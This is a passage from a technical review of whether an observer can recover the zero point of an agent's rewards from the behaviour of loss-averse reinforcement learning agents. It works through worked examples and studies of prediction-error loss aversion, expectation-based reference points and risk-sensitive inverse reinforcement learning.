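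In a short episode without discounting, the ranking determines the gaps only approximately. Suppose the lowest and highest rewards are 0 and 1 on the provisional scale, and a third reward u lies between them. Each episode has ten steps, and any steps not mentioned have reward 0. If the agent prefers seven steps of u to three steps of 1, then u is above 3/7. If it also prefers four steps of 1 to nine steps of u, then u is below 4/9. Longer episodes allow finer comparisons.

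The theorem also removes the obstacle that per-step loss aversion created. An ordinary reward can only produce affine transformations of the original return G, so none has a return equal to f(G) if f has a kink within the range of G. A whole-return agent therefore can't behave like an ordinary agent in every environment. It still may in some, such as Skalse and Abate's example of a tree-shaped environment, where each state has only one path leading to it and rewards stop at the end of a branch. A designer can choose the rewards at the ends of the branches so that the return matches any transformation of the original. An observer who sees the agent only in such an environment may mistake it for an ordinary agent with different rewards.

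To find the kink, the observer needs gambles. Suppose that on the last step of a five-step episode the agent can take a sure reward or an even chance of 5 less or 6 more. Let m be the return, in provisional units, if the agent takes the sure reward. The observer can vary m by letting the agent reach the last step with different running totals. If the kink lies at a return of 15, the agent takes the gamble when m is below 11 or above 19 and refuses it in between. For example:

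| m | Possible returns from the gamble | Felt value of m | Felt value of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 or 14 | −14 | −13 | Gamble |
| 15 | 10 or 21 | 0 | −2 | Sure reward |
| 22 | 17 or 28 | 7 | 7.5 | Gamble |

The refusals are centered on the kink. A larger λ widens their range equally on both sides, so the center stays at 15. A per-step agent ignores the running total, so the same observations also help identify which kind of loss aversion the agent has.

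Skalse and colleagues note that comparisons with softmax noise reveal exact differences in return, which error-free comparisons generally don't. A loss-averse agent's rate of mistakes would instead depend on differences in f(G), so the observer would infer distorted differences in return. For riskless comparisons, the observer should therefore look only at which of the two runs the agent picks more often.

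Lazzati and Metelli show that gambles can determine more than the position of a kink. They assume that the observer knows the reward and sees the agent's optimal policies in every possible environment of a given size, with at least three states, two actions and two steps. These policies determine the whole utility function once its values at the two ends of the range are fixed. But if the observer's rewards are off by c, the utility function that fits will be off by Hc along the return axis. Lazzati and Metelli leave open how to learn both the reward and the utility function from behavior. For a kinked function with a fixed reference return, comparing episodes of different lengths solves part of that problem.

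### Two horizons separate the offset from the reference return

Let B be the agent's reference return, measured on its own scale, and let every episode last exactly H steps. A provisional return of G corresponds to G + Hc on the agent's scale. The kink lies where G + Hc = B, so the observer finds it at

K = B − Hc

A single horizon gives one equation with two unknowns. If the observer finds the kink at 15 when H = 5, then B could be 15 with no offset, or 5 with an offset of −2. Now suppose the observer gives the same agent ten-step episodes and finds the kink at 25. The equations are

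B − 5c = 15

B − 10c = 25

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 5c = −10, so c = −2 and B = 5. The zero point of the agent's reward lies at 2 on the provisional scale. In both kinds of episode, the agent treats a total of 5 on its own scale as neither a gain nor a loss.

When the observer lengthens an episode by five steps, the whole-return agent's behavior can reveal c, because the extra steps add 5c to its return but don't change its reference return. An ordinary agent's behavior would reveal nothing about c under the same conditions, since the observer sets the length of the episodes. Observing the whole-return agent halfway through an episode doesn't reveal c either. The running total changes how much more the agent needs to reach the kink, but c still applies to all H steps, so the observer again learns only B − Hc.

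The argument still holds with discounting. Over H steps, the offset adds c(1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ) to the return. For γ = 0.9, this is about 4.1c over five steps and 6.5c over ten, so two horizons still give two different equations. In an endless task, the offset always adds 10c at this discount factor, so the observer again has only one equation.

The weak point is the assumption that B doesn't depend on H. Suppose instead that B = b₀ + bH, so that the agent expects an extra b for each additional step. The kink then lies at

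K = b₀ + H(b − c)

and the observer can determine b₀ and b − c, but not b and c separately. The kinks at 15 and 25 give b₀ = 5 and b − c = 2, which any of the following agents would satisfy:

| Offset c | Reference return for H = 5 | Reference return for H = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 5 | 5 |
| −1 | 10 | 15 |
| 0 | 15 | 25 |
| 1 | 20 | 35 |

Adding a third horizon doesn't help, because all four agents would have their kink at 45 when H = 20. A kink elsewhere would show that B doesn't follow a straight line, but a kink at 45 would leave c undetermined. This is the symmetry from the start of the section, since adding b to each reward and bH to the reference return doesn't change the agent's behavior.

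Whether the reference return stays the same across horizons depends on the agent. A taxi driver who aims for 200 dollars in a normal shift would probably aim for more in a shift twice as long. An artificial agent may have a constant reference return because its designer set one. In the objective that Lepel and Barakat study, the designer chooses a number x₀, and the agent compares its total reward with x₀. If the designer uses the same x₀ for both horizons, the two-horizon calculation works.

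The observer may also be able to shift the agent's total directly. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) study agents that start each episode with a "stock", an amount that counts toward the return before the agent has done anything. If the agent maximizes expected return, the stock doesn't affect the best policy. If it maximizes a nonlinear function of the total, the stock may change how it acts. The researchers trained a single agent on the video game Pong and used the stock to set the score it should aim for.

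An offset over a fixed horizon has the same effect as a starting stock of Hc. If the observer adds a known stock w, the kink moves from B − Hc to B − Hc − w. The shift is the same whatever the values of B and c, so it doesn't separate them, but it can move the kink into the range of available returns. Suppose the provisional returns available to an agent range from 20 to 40 and its kink lies at 15. All its outcomes are gains, so no gamble reveals the kink. Starting the agent 10 in debt (w = −10) moves the kink to 25, where gambles can locate it. This works only if the agent counts the debt toward its total and doesn't lower its reference return to match.

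### The conditions

With a fixed reference point and an agent that can't influence the length of its episodes, the observer can recover the offset under the following conditions:

- Some gambles have outcomes on both sides of the boundary between gains and losses.
- The observer knows the gaps between rewards, undistorted by the gain-loss function. Under whole-return loss aversion, riskless choices can supply them. Under per-step loss aversion, they have to come from something other than the agent's choices.
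- The gambles are varied enough to leave only one possible position for the boundary.
- The observer knows the reference point on the agent's own scale. Under whole-return loss aversion, the observer can instead compare two horizons, provided that the reference return is the same for both.
- The observer knows λ or uses gambles that locate the kink without it, and the agent takes probabilities at face value instead of weighting them differently for gains and losses.

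## Loss-averse objectives under which the offset stays hidden

The offset stays hidden when the reference point rises along with the rewards. This happens in several well-known models of loss aversion, where the agent compares what it gets with something it has learned, expected or averaged from the same rewards.

Several examples below return to the choice between a certain 0 and an even chance of −2 or +3. An agent with λ = 2 and a reference point at 0 refuses this gamble, and it still refuses after we add 5 to every outcome if its reference point also rises by 5. As before, the gain-loss function is piecewise linear, with slope 1 for gains and 2 for losses, unless stated otherwise. Calculations without a named source are original to this section.

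### Loss aversion applied to prediction errors

Q-learning is a standard method by which an agent learns from experience. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from each action in each state. After every step it compares the estimate with what happened, which gives the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here r is the reward the agent just received, and the maximum is over the actions available in the next state s′. A positive error means the step went better than the agent had estimated. Ordinary Q-learning then moves the estimate by a small fraction of the error.

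Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, proposed transforming these errors instead of the return. In the loss-averse version, a negative error counts for more than a positive one of the same size. Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to a wide class of functions u, including close approximations to prospect theory's curved gain-loss function. Their agent changes Q(s, a) at each step by

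learning rate × [u(δ) − r₀]

The number r₀ is called the acceptance level, and it is usually 0. Shen and colleagues prove that the estimates converge if the slope of u stays between two positive bounds, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The limit is the only solution of

E[u(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))] = r₀

With r₀ = 0 and the kink at 0, this means that positive and negative errors balance after the agent gives the negative ones extra weight. Beggs (2015), in *Reference Points and Learning*, interprets the learned value as the agent's reference point, so an outcome is a gain if it is better than what the agent has learned to expect in that state.

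Now add c to every reward in an endless task, and suppose that every Q rises by some amount k. The error then changes by

c + γk − k

which is 0 when k = c/(1 − γ). The raised estimates therefore solve the new equation, and since there is only one solution, the agent will learn them. For γ = 0.9 and c = 1, every Q rises by 10. The error gains 1 from the reward and 9 from the discounted value of the next state, and it loses 10 because the current estimate is higher. The input to u is the same as before, so the result holds for any u, however strongly it penalizes losses. The differences between the Q values also stay the same, so neither a softmax agent nor one that always takes the best action behaves differently.

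Suppose the agent faces the choice between 0 and the gamble at every step, forever:

| | No offset | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Q of the sure reward | 0 | 10 |
| Q of the gamble | −0.33 | 9.67 |
| Error after the good outcome | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Error after the bad outcome | −1.67 | −1.67 |

The bad outcome's error counts double and balances the good outcome's. An agent that maximizes expected return would value the gamble at 0.5 more than the sure reward, but this agent values it at 0.33 less. Its choices show loss aversion, and an observer could use them to estimate λ, but they contain no information about c.

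The argument fails if the agent can end the episode, because the value after termination stays at 0 instead of rising with the others. It also fails early in learning. Shen and colleagues' algorithm starts every Q at 0, whatever the rewards are, so the first errors contain the whole offset.

For example, suppose an agent chooses between steady rewards of 1 and 2, starts with both Q estimates at 0, and always takes the action with the higher estimate. If it tries the 1 first, that estimate rises above 0 and the agent never tries the other action. With an offset of −3, the rewards become −2 and −1, so the first estimate falls below 0 and the agent switches, eventually finding the better action. An observer who knew the starting values could learn something about c from this, but an ordinary Q-learner would behave the same way, so the information doesn't come from loss aversion. In *Reward Centering*,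 Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) likewise found that standard learning methods performed much worse after a constant shift in the rewards.

Some evidence suggests that people's choices follow the prediction-error model. Shen and colleagues had 30 people invest up to 3 euros at a time in a fictional stock, for 80 rounds of three decisions each. They fitted three models to the choices: ordinary Q-learning, a version that applied u to each reward, and one that applied u to each error. They compared the models by the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters and is lower for better models. Applying u to the rewards lowered the score by 23 relative to ordinary Q-learning, and applying it to the errors lowered it by 500.

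The difference is large, but it comes from a single task. The version that transformed rewards also had its kink fixed at a monetary gain of 0, so the comparison doesn't rule out per-step loss aversion around another level.

Beggs contrasts the prediction-error agent with one that uses the same reference point V̄ in every state. Such an agent might work less in a good state even though effort yields more reward there, like a taxi driver who goes home early after reaching the day's target. If V̄ is a fixed number, an offset can affect this agent's choices. But if V̄ is an average of the learned state values, it rises by c/(1 − γ) just as they do, and the offset cancels again.

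### Moving the kink and the acceptance level together

In *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017) allow the kink to lie at any error y₀, not just 0. They write the acceptance level as the gain-loss function's value at some error ȳ, so an agent with a single certain outcome would settle on an estimate that leaves an error of ȳ.

If we raise both y₀ and ȳ by d, the agent lowers every Q by d/(1 − γ), which raises every error by d. With γ = 0.9 and d = 1, every Q falls by 10. Each error stays as far from the kink as before, and the agent makes the same choices.

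The distance between ȳ and y₀ does affect behavior. In the example with 0 and the gamble, the agent refuses the gamble if ȳ and y₀ are less than 1 apart and accepts it if they are more than 1 apart, whichever is larger. At a distance of 3, for instance, both of the gamble's errors fall on the same side of the kink, so the agent weighs them equally and prefers the gamble for its higher average.

An observer could measure this distance by varying the gamble, but could not use it to work out which reward counts as zero. The distance is between two errors, and each error is already a difference between what the agent got and what it had estimated.

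*Gradient–Based Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, by Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, uses an algorithm to fit such models to observed behavior. In its experiments, the kink and the acceptance level are both 0. Setting their shared level to 0 is harmless because the agent's choices don't depend on it, but assuming that the two are equal restricts what the agent can be like.

### Reference points set by expectations

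In the mid-1980s, economists proposed that people feel disappointed when an outcome is worse than what they had expected on average. In *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2006) developed a related model in which the reference point is the person's recent rational expectations. If those expectations are uncertain, the person compares the outcome with each outcome that might have happened.

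Let r(x) be the intrinsic utility of an outcome x, and suppose the person expected outcomes x₁, x₂, … with probabilities q₁, q₂, …. Following the presentation by O'Donoghue and Sprenger, the total value of x in the two models is

Disappointment: r(x) + η f(r(x) − Σ qₘ r(xₘ))

Kőszegi and Rabin: r(x) + η Σ qₘ f(r(x) − r(xₘ))

where f is the gain-loss function and η sets how much gains and losses matter compared with intrinsic utility. If we add c to the intrinsic utility of every outcome, the expected outcomes also rise by c, and so does their average. The differences inside f don't change. Only the first term rises, and it rises by c for every option, so the person ranks the options as before.

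Suppose η = 1 and the choice is between a certain 0 and an even chance of losing 10 or winning 12. If the person commits to the gamble well in advance, they come to expect it, and they compare the actual outcome with each possible one. A quarter of these comparisons are between a win and a possible loss, which is a gain of 22. Another quarter are between a loss and a possible win, which is a loss of 22 that counts as 44. The gamble's average is 1 and its gain-loss part is −5.5, for a total of −4.5, so the person prefers the certain 0. With an offset of 20, the gamble is worth 15.5 and the certain option 20, so the gap is still 4.5.

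If the person makes a plan first and chooses later, Kőszegi and Rabin require the plan to be one that the person would carry out, given that they expect to. They call such a plan a personal equilibrium. There can be more than one:

| Expected option | Value of the certain 0 | Value of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The certain 0 | 0 | −3 | The certain 0 |
| The gamble | −7 | −4.5 | The gamble |

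An offset adds c to all four values, so the same plans remain equilibria. The table also shows that two people with the same rewards and the same λ can make different choices because they had different plans. An observer who assumed a fixed reference point might mistakenly attribute the difference to an offset.

Kőszegi and Rabin also consider choices that take people by surprise, so that their expectations don't come from the choice itself. These choices look like an exception. Suppose a person expects a certain 0 and is unexpectedly offered a choice between a certain 20 and an even chance of 10 or 32. Every outcome is a gain, and the person prefers the gamble, which has a value of 42 compared with 40 for the certain 20. But the same person would refuse a surprise gamble with an even chance of −10 or 12.

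But here the experimenter has added 20 to the options without changing the expected outcome. An offset in the person's reward function would also apply to the expected outcome, so it would cancel. The experiment can show where the person's expectation lies among the payoffs, but not which payoff has a reward of zero.

The offset c also cancels in the dynamic model of Kőszegi and Rabin's *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans*. In that model, people feel gains and losses when their beliefs about present and future consumption change, and both the old and new beliefs contain c. Without uncertainty, behavior may show no loss aversion. In Kőszegi and Rabin's 2006 model, choices in a deterministic environment maximize intrinsic utility.

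Faruk Gul's 1991 theory of disappointment aversion uses a different expectation as the reference point, the gamble's certainty equivalent. This is the sure amount that the person finds as good as the gamble, taking disappointment into account. Beggs shows that an agent with two-slope prediction errors learns exactly this quantity in a one-step problem with outcomes measured in utility. The −0.33 in the earlier table is the certainty equivalent of the gamble between −2 and +3. Adding 5 to every outcome raises it to 4.67, which is still 0.33 below the certain alternative, now 5.

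The result requires the constant to be added to utility rather than to money. Adding 5 dollars to every payoff can change the choices of a person who values each extra dollar less as they get richer, but that change comes from the curvature of their utility for money.

### Reference points that track past rewards

A reference point can also follow the agent's recent rewards. Suppose that after each step the agent moves its reference point ρ a tenth of the way toward the reward R it has just received:

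new ρ = ρ + 0.1 × (R − ρ)

Let ρ start at 0 whatever the offset is. If every reward is c higher, the first outcome is c higher relative to the reference point. After one step the reference point has absorbed a tenth of c, and after t steps there remains

c × 0.9ᵗ

About 48% of the offset's effect is left after 7 steps, 12% after 20 and 1% after 44, so only the agent's early behavior is informative about the offset.

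Suppose an agent with per-step loss aversion receives the same sure reward at every step and ignores how its current reward will affect its later reference points. The observer offers it one gamble that would give 2 less or 3 more than the sure reward, with equal probability. The agent refuses the gamble when the sure reward is within 1 of the reference point and accepts it otherwise.

With no offset, the sure reward is 0 and the agent always refuses the gamble. With an offset of 5, it accepts the gamble for the first 16 steps, until the reference point is within 1 of the sure reward, and then refuses. An observer who knew the update rate and the starting point could calculate the size of c from the step at which the agent switches. An offset of −5 produces a switch at the same step, so finding the sign would require a gamble with unequal odds.

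The method gets less precise for large offsets, because doubling c delays the switch by only six or seven steps. Offsets between −1 and 1 cause no switch with this gamble. The method also requires that the reference point start at 0. If a person has lived with the same rewards for years, their reference point already contains c, and the observer learns nothing about c even from the first gamble. An artificial agent may be easier to study if its program resets the reference point to 0 at the start of each episode, since the observer then sees the informative steps in every episode.

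Designers sometimes build in this kind of adjustment for reasons unrelated to loss aversion. Naik and colleagues subtract a running average of past rewards from each new reward, because large constants in the estimated values make learning harder. In one of their examples, an agent cycles through three states and earns a reward of 3 once per cycle, an average of 1 per step. With γ = 0.9, the state values are 11.07, 8.97 and 9.96. Subtracting the average reward lowers each value by 10, to 1.07, −1.03 and −0.04, which makes the differences easier to see.

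Adding c to every reward raises the uncentered values by c/(1 − γ) and leaves the centered values unchanged. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) reports that a related form of centering raised average reward rates on simulated robotics tasks, so designers have a practical reason to use it. If an agent that uses centering also weighs negative centered rewards more heavily than positive ones, its boundary between gains and losses is its own average reward, and the offset soon stops affecting its behavior.

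A moving reference point hides the offset only if the offset shifts it and whatever the agent compares with it by the same amount. In *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) simulate people with prospect-theory preferences in repeated two-player games. In one version, the reference point is a running average that starts at 0 and keeps 95% of its old value at each step. If the player compared each payoff with this average, less than 1% of an offset's effect would remain after 90 steps of a 50,000-step run.

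The learning players in the simulation, however, compare the reference point with learned values from which the algorithm has already subtracted the average payoff. An offset raises the reference point by c but does not change these values, so it can affect choices for the whole run.

Waldner and colleagues also try a reference point that tracks the opponent's payoffs. This reference point rises with c if c applies to both players' payoffs, but c does not directly change it if c applies only to the player's own.

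### Exponential utility and coherent risk measures

Some objectives make an agent cautious without any reference point. An agent with exponential utility maximizes the average of −exp(−aX), where X is the outcome and a > 0 sets the degree of caution. Adding c to every outcome multiplies this average by exp(−ac) for every option, so the ranking doesn't change. With a = 0.5, the gamble between −2 and +3 is worth the same as a certain −0.77, and after adding 5 it is worth a certain 4.23. Ratliff and Mazumdar make this property, translation invariance, part of the definition of a monetary risk measure: adding a sure amount m to every outcome must change the measure by exactly m. Coherent risk measures are a subclass, so they have the property too. One of them is conditional value at risk, the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. With that share set to one half, the same gamble scores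 −2 and the sure option scores 0, and adding 5 to every outcome raises these scores to 3 and 5. Over a fixed number of steps H, adding c to every reward adds Hc to every return, so the ranking again stays the same. Conditional value at risk separates bad outcomes from good ones at a quantile of the gamble itself, so the boundary shifts with the outcomes.

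## Inverse reinforcement learning for risk-sensitive agents

An observer of a loss-averse agent has to infer both the agent's rewards and the function that turns gains and losses into felt value. Existing algorithms learn one or both from demonstrations, which are recordings of what the agent did. None of the experiments described below recovered the zero point of the rewards. In some, the researchers supplied the rewards, including their zero point. In others, they modeled the agent so that adding a constant to the rewards has no effect.

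As before, the gain-loss function has slope 1 for gains and 2 for losses unless stated otherwise. Calculations without a named source are original to this section.

### Drivers and coherent risk measures

*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) builds on earlier work by Majumdar and colleagues. The paper describes behavior in terms of costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, and assumes that a person judges an uncertain cost by a coherent risk measure. If there are finitely many possible outcomes, every such measure equals the highest average cost over some set of probability distributions, which the paper calls the risk envelope. A risk-neutral person's envelope contains only the true distribution, while the envelope of someone who considers only the worst case contains every distribution.

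To estimate the envelope from single decisions with known costs, Singh and colleagues start with every possible distribution and use each observed action to rule some out. Suppose a driver can follow another car closely, which costs 0 if that car keeps going and 8 if it brakes, or hang back, which costs 3 either way. If the driver hangs back, the envelope must include a braking probability of at least 3/8. If the driver would follow closely when braking costs only 4, the envelope contains no braking probability above 3/4. In a simulated test with three possible disturbances, about 20 observations were enough to approximate the true envelope closely.

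Singh and colleagues also consider a person whose costs are unknown. The cost is then a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to the car in front, and the observer must learn the weights as well as the envelope. They require the weights to be nonnegative and to add up to 1. This normalizes away the offset, which they justify by noting that neither a constant shift in the costs nor a positive rescaling changes the person's choices. In the example, adding 5 to every cost gives 5, 13 and 8, and hanging back still implies a braking probability of at least 3/8.

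Ten people drove in a simulator to test the method. They had to follow another car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the car kept going, sped up, slowed down or changed lanes, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, which the participants didn't know. After a minute of practice, each person drove for one minute to provide training data and another minute to test the predictions.

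The fitted model predicted the distance between the cars better than a risk-neutral model did for all ten people. The improvement ranged from 2.6% to 22% and averaged about 11%. The person for whom the prediction improved most stayed about six car lengths behind, and the inferred envelope gave braking a probability between about 0.5 and 0.85. A person whom the model classified as risk-neutral stayed about three car lengths behind.

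These results are good evidence that a risk-neutral model misses something about cautious drivers, but their caution could be due to loss aversion, a mistaken belief about how often the other car brakes, or both. A coherent risk measure has no reference point, so it can only represent caution as pessimism about probabilities.

Adding the same amount to every payoff, which the driving game did not do, could reveal the difference. An agent with a reference point fixed at 0 refuses an even chance of −2 or +3 in favor of a certain 0, but accepts the gamble when every payoff is 5 higher. Under a coherent risk measure, the first choice implies that the worst-case probability of the lower payoff is at least 0.6, and the second implies that it is at most 0.6. No envelope is consistent with both choices unless the agent was exactly indifferent each time.

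### Fitting the gain-loss function when the rewards are known

Mazumdar and colleagues start from the opposite end. They know the rewards and want to learn the gain-loss function, for an agent that applies it to prediction errors. They assume that the agent has finished learning and chooses by the softmax rule. Their algorithm then works as follows:

1. Guess the parameters of the gain-loss function.
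2. Compute the Q values that an agent with this function would have learned.
3. Turn the Q values into action probabilities and calculate how likely the recorded actions are.
4. Calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect that likelihood, adjust the parameters to raise it, and return to step 2.

The fourth step is the difficult one, because changing a parameter changes every Q value, and the Q values depend on one another. Mazumdar and colleagues use a theorem that gives the derivatives as the solution of a second set of equations, similar to those for the Q values. The theorem requires the slope of the gain-loss function to stay within bounds.

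The researchers tested the algorithm on simulated agents in a grid of squares. An agent could move in eight directions and went where it intended with probability 0.93. One kind of final square gave a reward of −1, another gave +1, and all remaining squares gave 0.1. Each agent had one of three functions: prospect theory's curve, a logarithmic approximation to it, or an exponential function with a single parameter. For each function, they chose settings that produced four behaviors, ranging from a risk-neutral "Fast" route to a very cautious "Hide". They then fitted the same type of function to 10,000 recorded runs.

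The table shows the average error per square, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and fitted action probabilities and can range from 0 to 2.

| Behavior | Prospect theory's curve | Logarithmic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.033 | 0.0045 | 0.0003 |
| Mid | 0.026 | 0.011 | 0.0093 |
| Long | 0.076 | 0.014 | 0.0017 |
| Hide | 0.144 | 0.050 | 0.0009 |

All the errors were small, and every fitted function reproduced the agent's most likely route. The fit was worst for prospect theory's curve, probably because its slope is unbounded at the reference point, so the theorem doesn't apply there.

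The errors measure differences in actions, though, and quite different functions can lead to similar actions. In a second test, the researchers fitted all three functions to an agent with prospect theory's curve. The logarithmic function had an average error of 0.021, slightly below the 0.026 of the correct function type. The exponential function, which has no kink and no reference point, had a larger error of 0.095 but still predicted the agent's most likely route. So a correctly predicted route doesn't show that the agent has a boundary between gains and losses, or where that boundary lies.

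Mazumdar and colleagues assumed the zero twice, by taking the rewards as given and by fixing the reference point and the acceptance level at 0. In an endless task, an error in the given zero does not affect the estimate of loss aversion. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the prediction errors unchanged once the agent has finished learning, so an observer whose rewards were all 5 too high would fit the same function.

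In their second example, unlike the first, the agent can end the episode. A simulated passenger sees the current price of a ride and decides whether to take it or wait. The researchers took prices and travel times from Uber data for Washington, D.C., but set the waiting penalty and the passenger's satisfaction with a ride themselves.

Suppose the passenger is one step from the deadline, at which a ride becomes compulsory. Adding 1 to every reward adds 1 to the value of riding now. It adds 1.95 to the value of waiting, because the passenger collects an extra 1 for the wait and a discounted 0.95 for the ride that follows. With the experiment's softmax setting, a passenger who was equally likely to ride or wait would now wait about 62% of the time. The offset would affect behavior here even without loss aversion.

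In the journal version of their work, published in 2020, Ratliff and Mazumdar deal with the unbounded slope. They shift each branch of the curve slightly, so that for gains it becomes

v(y) = k(y − y₀ + ε)^ζ − kε^ζ

where y is the prediction error, y₀ is the reference point, k sets the weight of gains, ζ is the exponent and ε is a small positive number. The second term keeps v at 0 when y = y₀. With k = 1, ζ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the slope just above the reference point is 5 instead of infinite. Losses have the same form with the signs reversed and their own weight and exponent, so the function can still be steeper for losses.

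Ratliff and Mazumdar tested this version on five kinds of simulated behavior, with 1,000 runs of each. The algorithm can get stuck at a suboptimal solution, so they started it from five random guesses and kept the best result. The modified curve was faster to fit than the original and gave more accurate policies. The reference point and the acceptance level were again 0, and they list how to estimate these two values among the open questions at the end of the paper.

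In *Learning prospect theory value function and reference point*, Nar, Ratliff and Sastry (2017) had already treated the reference point as something to learn, for an agent that makes decisions in sequence. But as before, knowing the reference point on the observer's scale isn't enough to determine the offset.

### A utility function for the whole return

Lazzati and Metelli also assume that the observer knows the rewards, but their agent evaluates the whole return. It follows a policy that maximizes

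E[U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)]

where U is the utility function to be learned and H is the fixed number of steps. Every reward lies between 0 and 1, so the return lies between 0 and H. The function U must be continuous and strictly increasing, with U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H.

The two fixed values of U don't restrict the agent's choices, since they only set the scale and level of U. But fixing them also erases the usual sign of where losses begin. Suppose an episode has ten steps and the agent's kink lies at a return of 2.5. Before normalization, felt value runs from −5 at a return of 0 to 7.5 at a return of 10, and is 0 at the kink. To satisfy the two conditions, we add 5 and multiply by 0.8:

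U(G) = 0.8 × [f(G − 2.5) + 5]

Here f is the gain-loss function and G is the return. At the kink, U is now 4 and its slope falls from 1.6 to 0.8. An observer who assumed that U equals 0 at the reference point would wrongly place that point at the lowest possible return, although the slope still changes at the true reference point.

Assuming that the rewards are known matters more, because the position of the kink depends on both the offset c and the agent's reference return B. A kink at 2.5 fits both an agent with c = 0 and B = 2.5 and one with c = 1 and B = 12.5, and the method would give the same U for both even with unlimited data.

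### Fifteen people and a running total

Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that an agent's choice depends only on its current state. Lazzati and Metelli argue that this is unrealistic for people who care about risk. In their example, a person chooses between 50 euros for certain and a gamble that pays either 150 euros or nothing. They expect most people to gamble if they have already earned 1,000 euros, and to take the 50 euros if they have earned nothing. They also construct a four-step environment in which ignoring the reward earned so far lowers an agent's expected utility by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 4.

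To see whether people behave this way, Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their lab what they would do in a five-step environment with monetary rewards. Each person gave an action for different combinations of state, step and running total. Ten of them chose different actions depending on the running total.

This is evidence against models in which only the current state matters, including the per-step loss aversion described earlier. It is weak evidence about real behavior, because the sample was small and people described their choices instead of making them over time. The questions also mentioned the running total, which may have encouraged people to consider it.

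The study provides even less evidence for a kink, because a smooth utility function can also make a person more willing to gamble as their total rises. To distinguish a kink from a smooth curve, an observer would have to check whether caution is concentrated around one particular total.

### What one environment can't settle

Even with known rewards, behavior in a single environment usually leaves many possible utility functions. Suppose an agent chooses a certain return of 3 over an even chance of 0 or 8. The gamble has the higher average return, so the agent isn't risk-neutral. Even if the observer knows that the agent's utility function has a single kink and that λ = 2, the kink could lie anywhere from 2 to 4.

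Two agents in this range can disagree about the next gamble:

| Option | Felt value, kink at 2.5 | Felt value, kink at 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain 3 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Even chance of 0 or 8 | 0.25 | −1.25 |
| Certain 3.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Even chance of 2.5 or 5 | 1.25 | −0.25 |

Both agents refuse the first gamble, but only the agent with its kink at 2.5 accepts the second. An observer who picked the wrong kink would fully account for the first choice but mispredict the second.

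Lazzati and Metelli prove that this can happen when either the transition probabilities or the rewards change. They construct cases in which two utility functions fit the same behavior in one environment but share no optimal policy in another. Even in the original environment, a policy that is almost optimal under one fitting utility function can fall short of the optimum by at least 1 under another. Two fitting functions can also give the same policy expected utilities that differ by 1.

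These ambiguities disappear in the ideal case described earlier, where the observer sees every optimal policy in every possible environment of a given size. The observer can then find environments in which two actions are equally good. With the kink at 2.5, for instance, a certain return of 2.5 is as good as an even chance of 1.5 or 4.5. A risk-neutral agent would be indifferent if the chance of 4.5 were one third. Each probability at which the agent is indifferent gives a ratio between differences in utility, and the observer can combine the ratios from gambles over overlapping ranges to recover the complete utility function.

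No observer can collect that much data, but the result shows that the ambiguity isn't inherent in the model of the agent. The result doesn't help with the offset, however, because all the environments have the same number of steps, so the observer can't compare kinks at different horizons to separate c from B. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithms for limited data also assume a common horizon, for simplicity.

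### Learning the utility function from limited data

The first of these algorithms, CATY-UL, tests a utility function that the observer proposes. For each environment, it estimates the highest expected utility the agent could have achieved under this function and subtracts the expected utility of the agent's behavior. It accepts the function if the sum of these differences over all environments is small enough. To find the best policy, the algorithm includes the running total of rewards in the state and rounds it to a grid of values, because the number of possible totals could otherwise grow exponentially with the number of steps.

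In the example with the certain 3, a risk-neutral utility function gives the agent's choice a value of 3 and the gamble a value of 4, a shortfall of 1. The function with a kink at 2.5 gives the choice 4.4 and the gamble 4.2, so it has no shortfall and passes. The function with a kink at 3.5 also passes.

The second algorithm, TRACTOR-UL, searches for a utility function that fits the observed agent's behavior. It starts with any utility function, finds the best policy for it, and compares that policy's returns with the agent's. It then raises the utility of returns that the agent got more often than the policy did and lowers the utility of those it got less often. After each change, it adjusts the function so that it stays increasing and its slope stays within a chosen limit. Its output is the average of all the functions it produced.

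If we start with a risk-neutral function in the same example, its best policy takes the gamble and gets 0 or 8, while the agent always gets 3. The algorithm therefore raises the utility of 3 and lowers the utility of 8. The resulting function may well bend near 3, but only because the agent chose that return. The agent's kink could still be anywhere from 2 to 4. An observer who uses the method to look for a reference point should check whether the bend stays in place when the available returns change.

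Lazzati and Metelli ran TRACTOR-UL on their participants' answers and found that large adjustments worked best. For one participant, the best step size was 100, although utilities in a five-step episode only range from 0 to 5. They attribute this partly to the fact that many utility functions fit behavior in a single environment, so even a coarse search soon finds one. In simulations with several environments, the best step size could be much smaller. Adding environments increased the number of adjustments needed, but adding states or actions didn't.

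These tests show that the algorithm can find a utility function consistent with a person's answers, but not that it found the person's own function, which nobody knew.

### Learning rewards when the bias is known

Chan and colleagues simulated the reverse problem, in which the observer knows the bias exactly and has to infer the rewards. They used 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three rewards were unknown and each had four possible values, which gave 64 candidate combinations. The observer watched 3, 15 or 30 steps of behavior and used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each combination. Chan and colleagues measured success by the probability the observer assigned to the true one.

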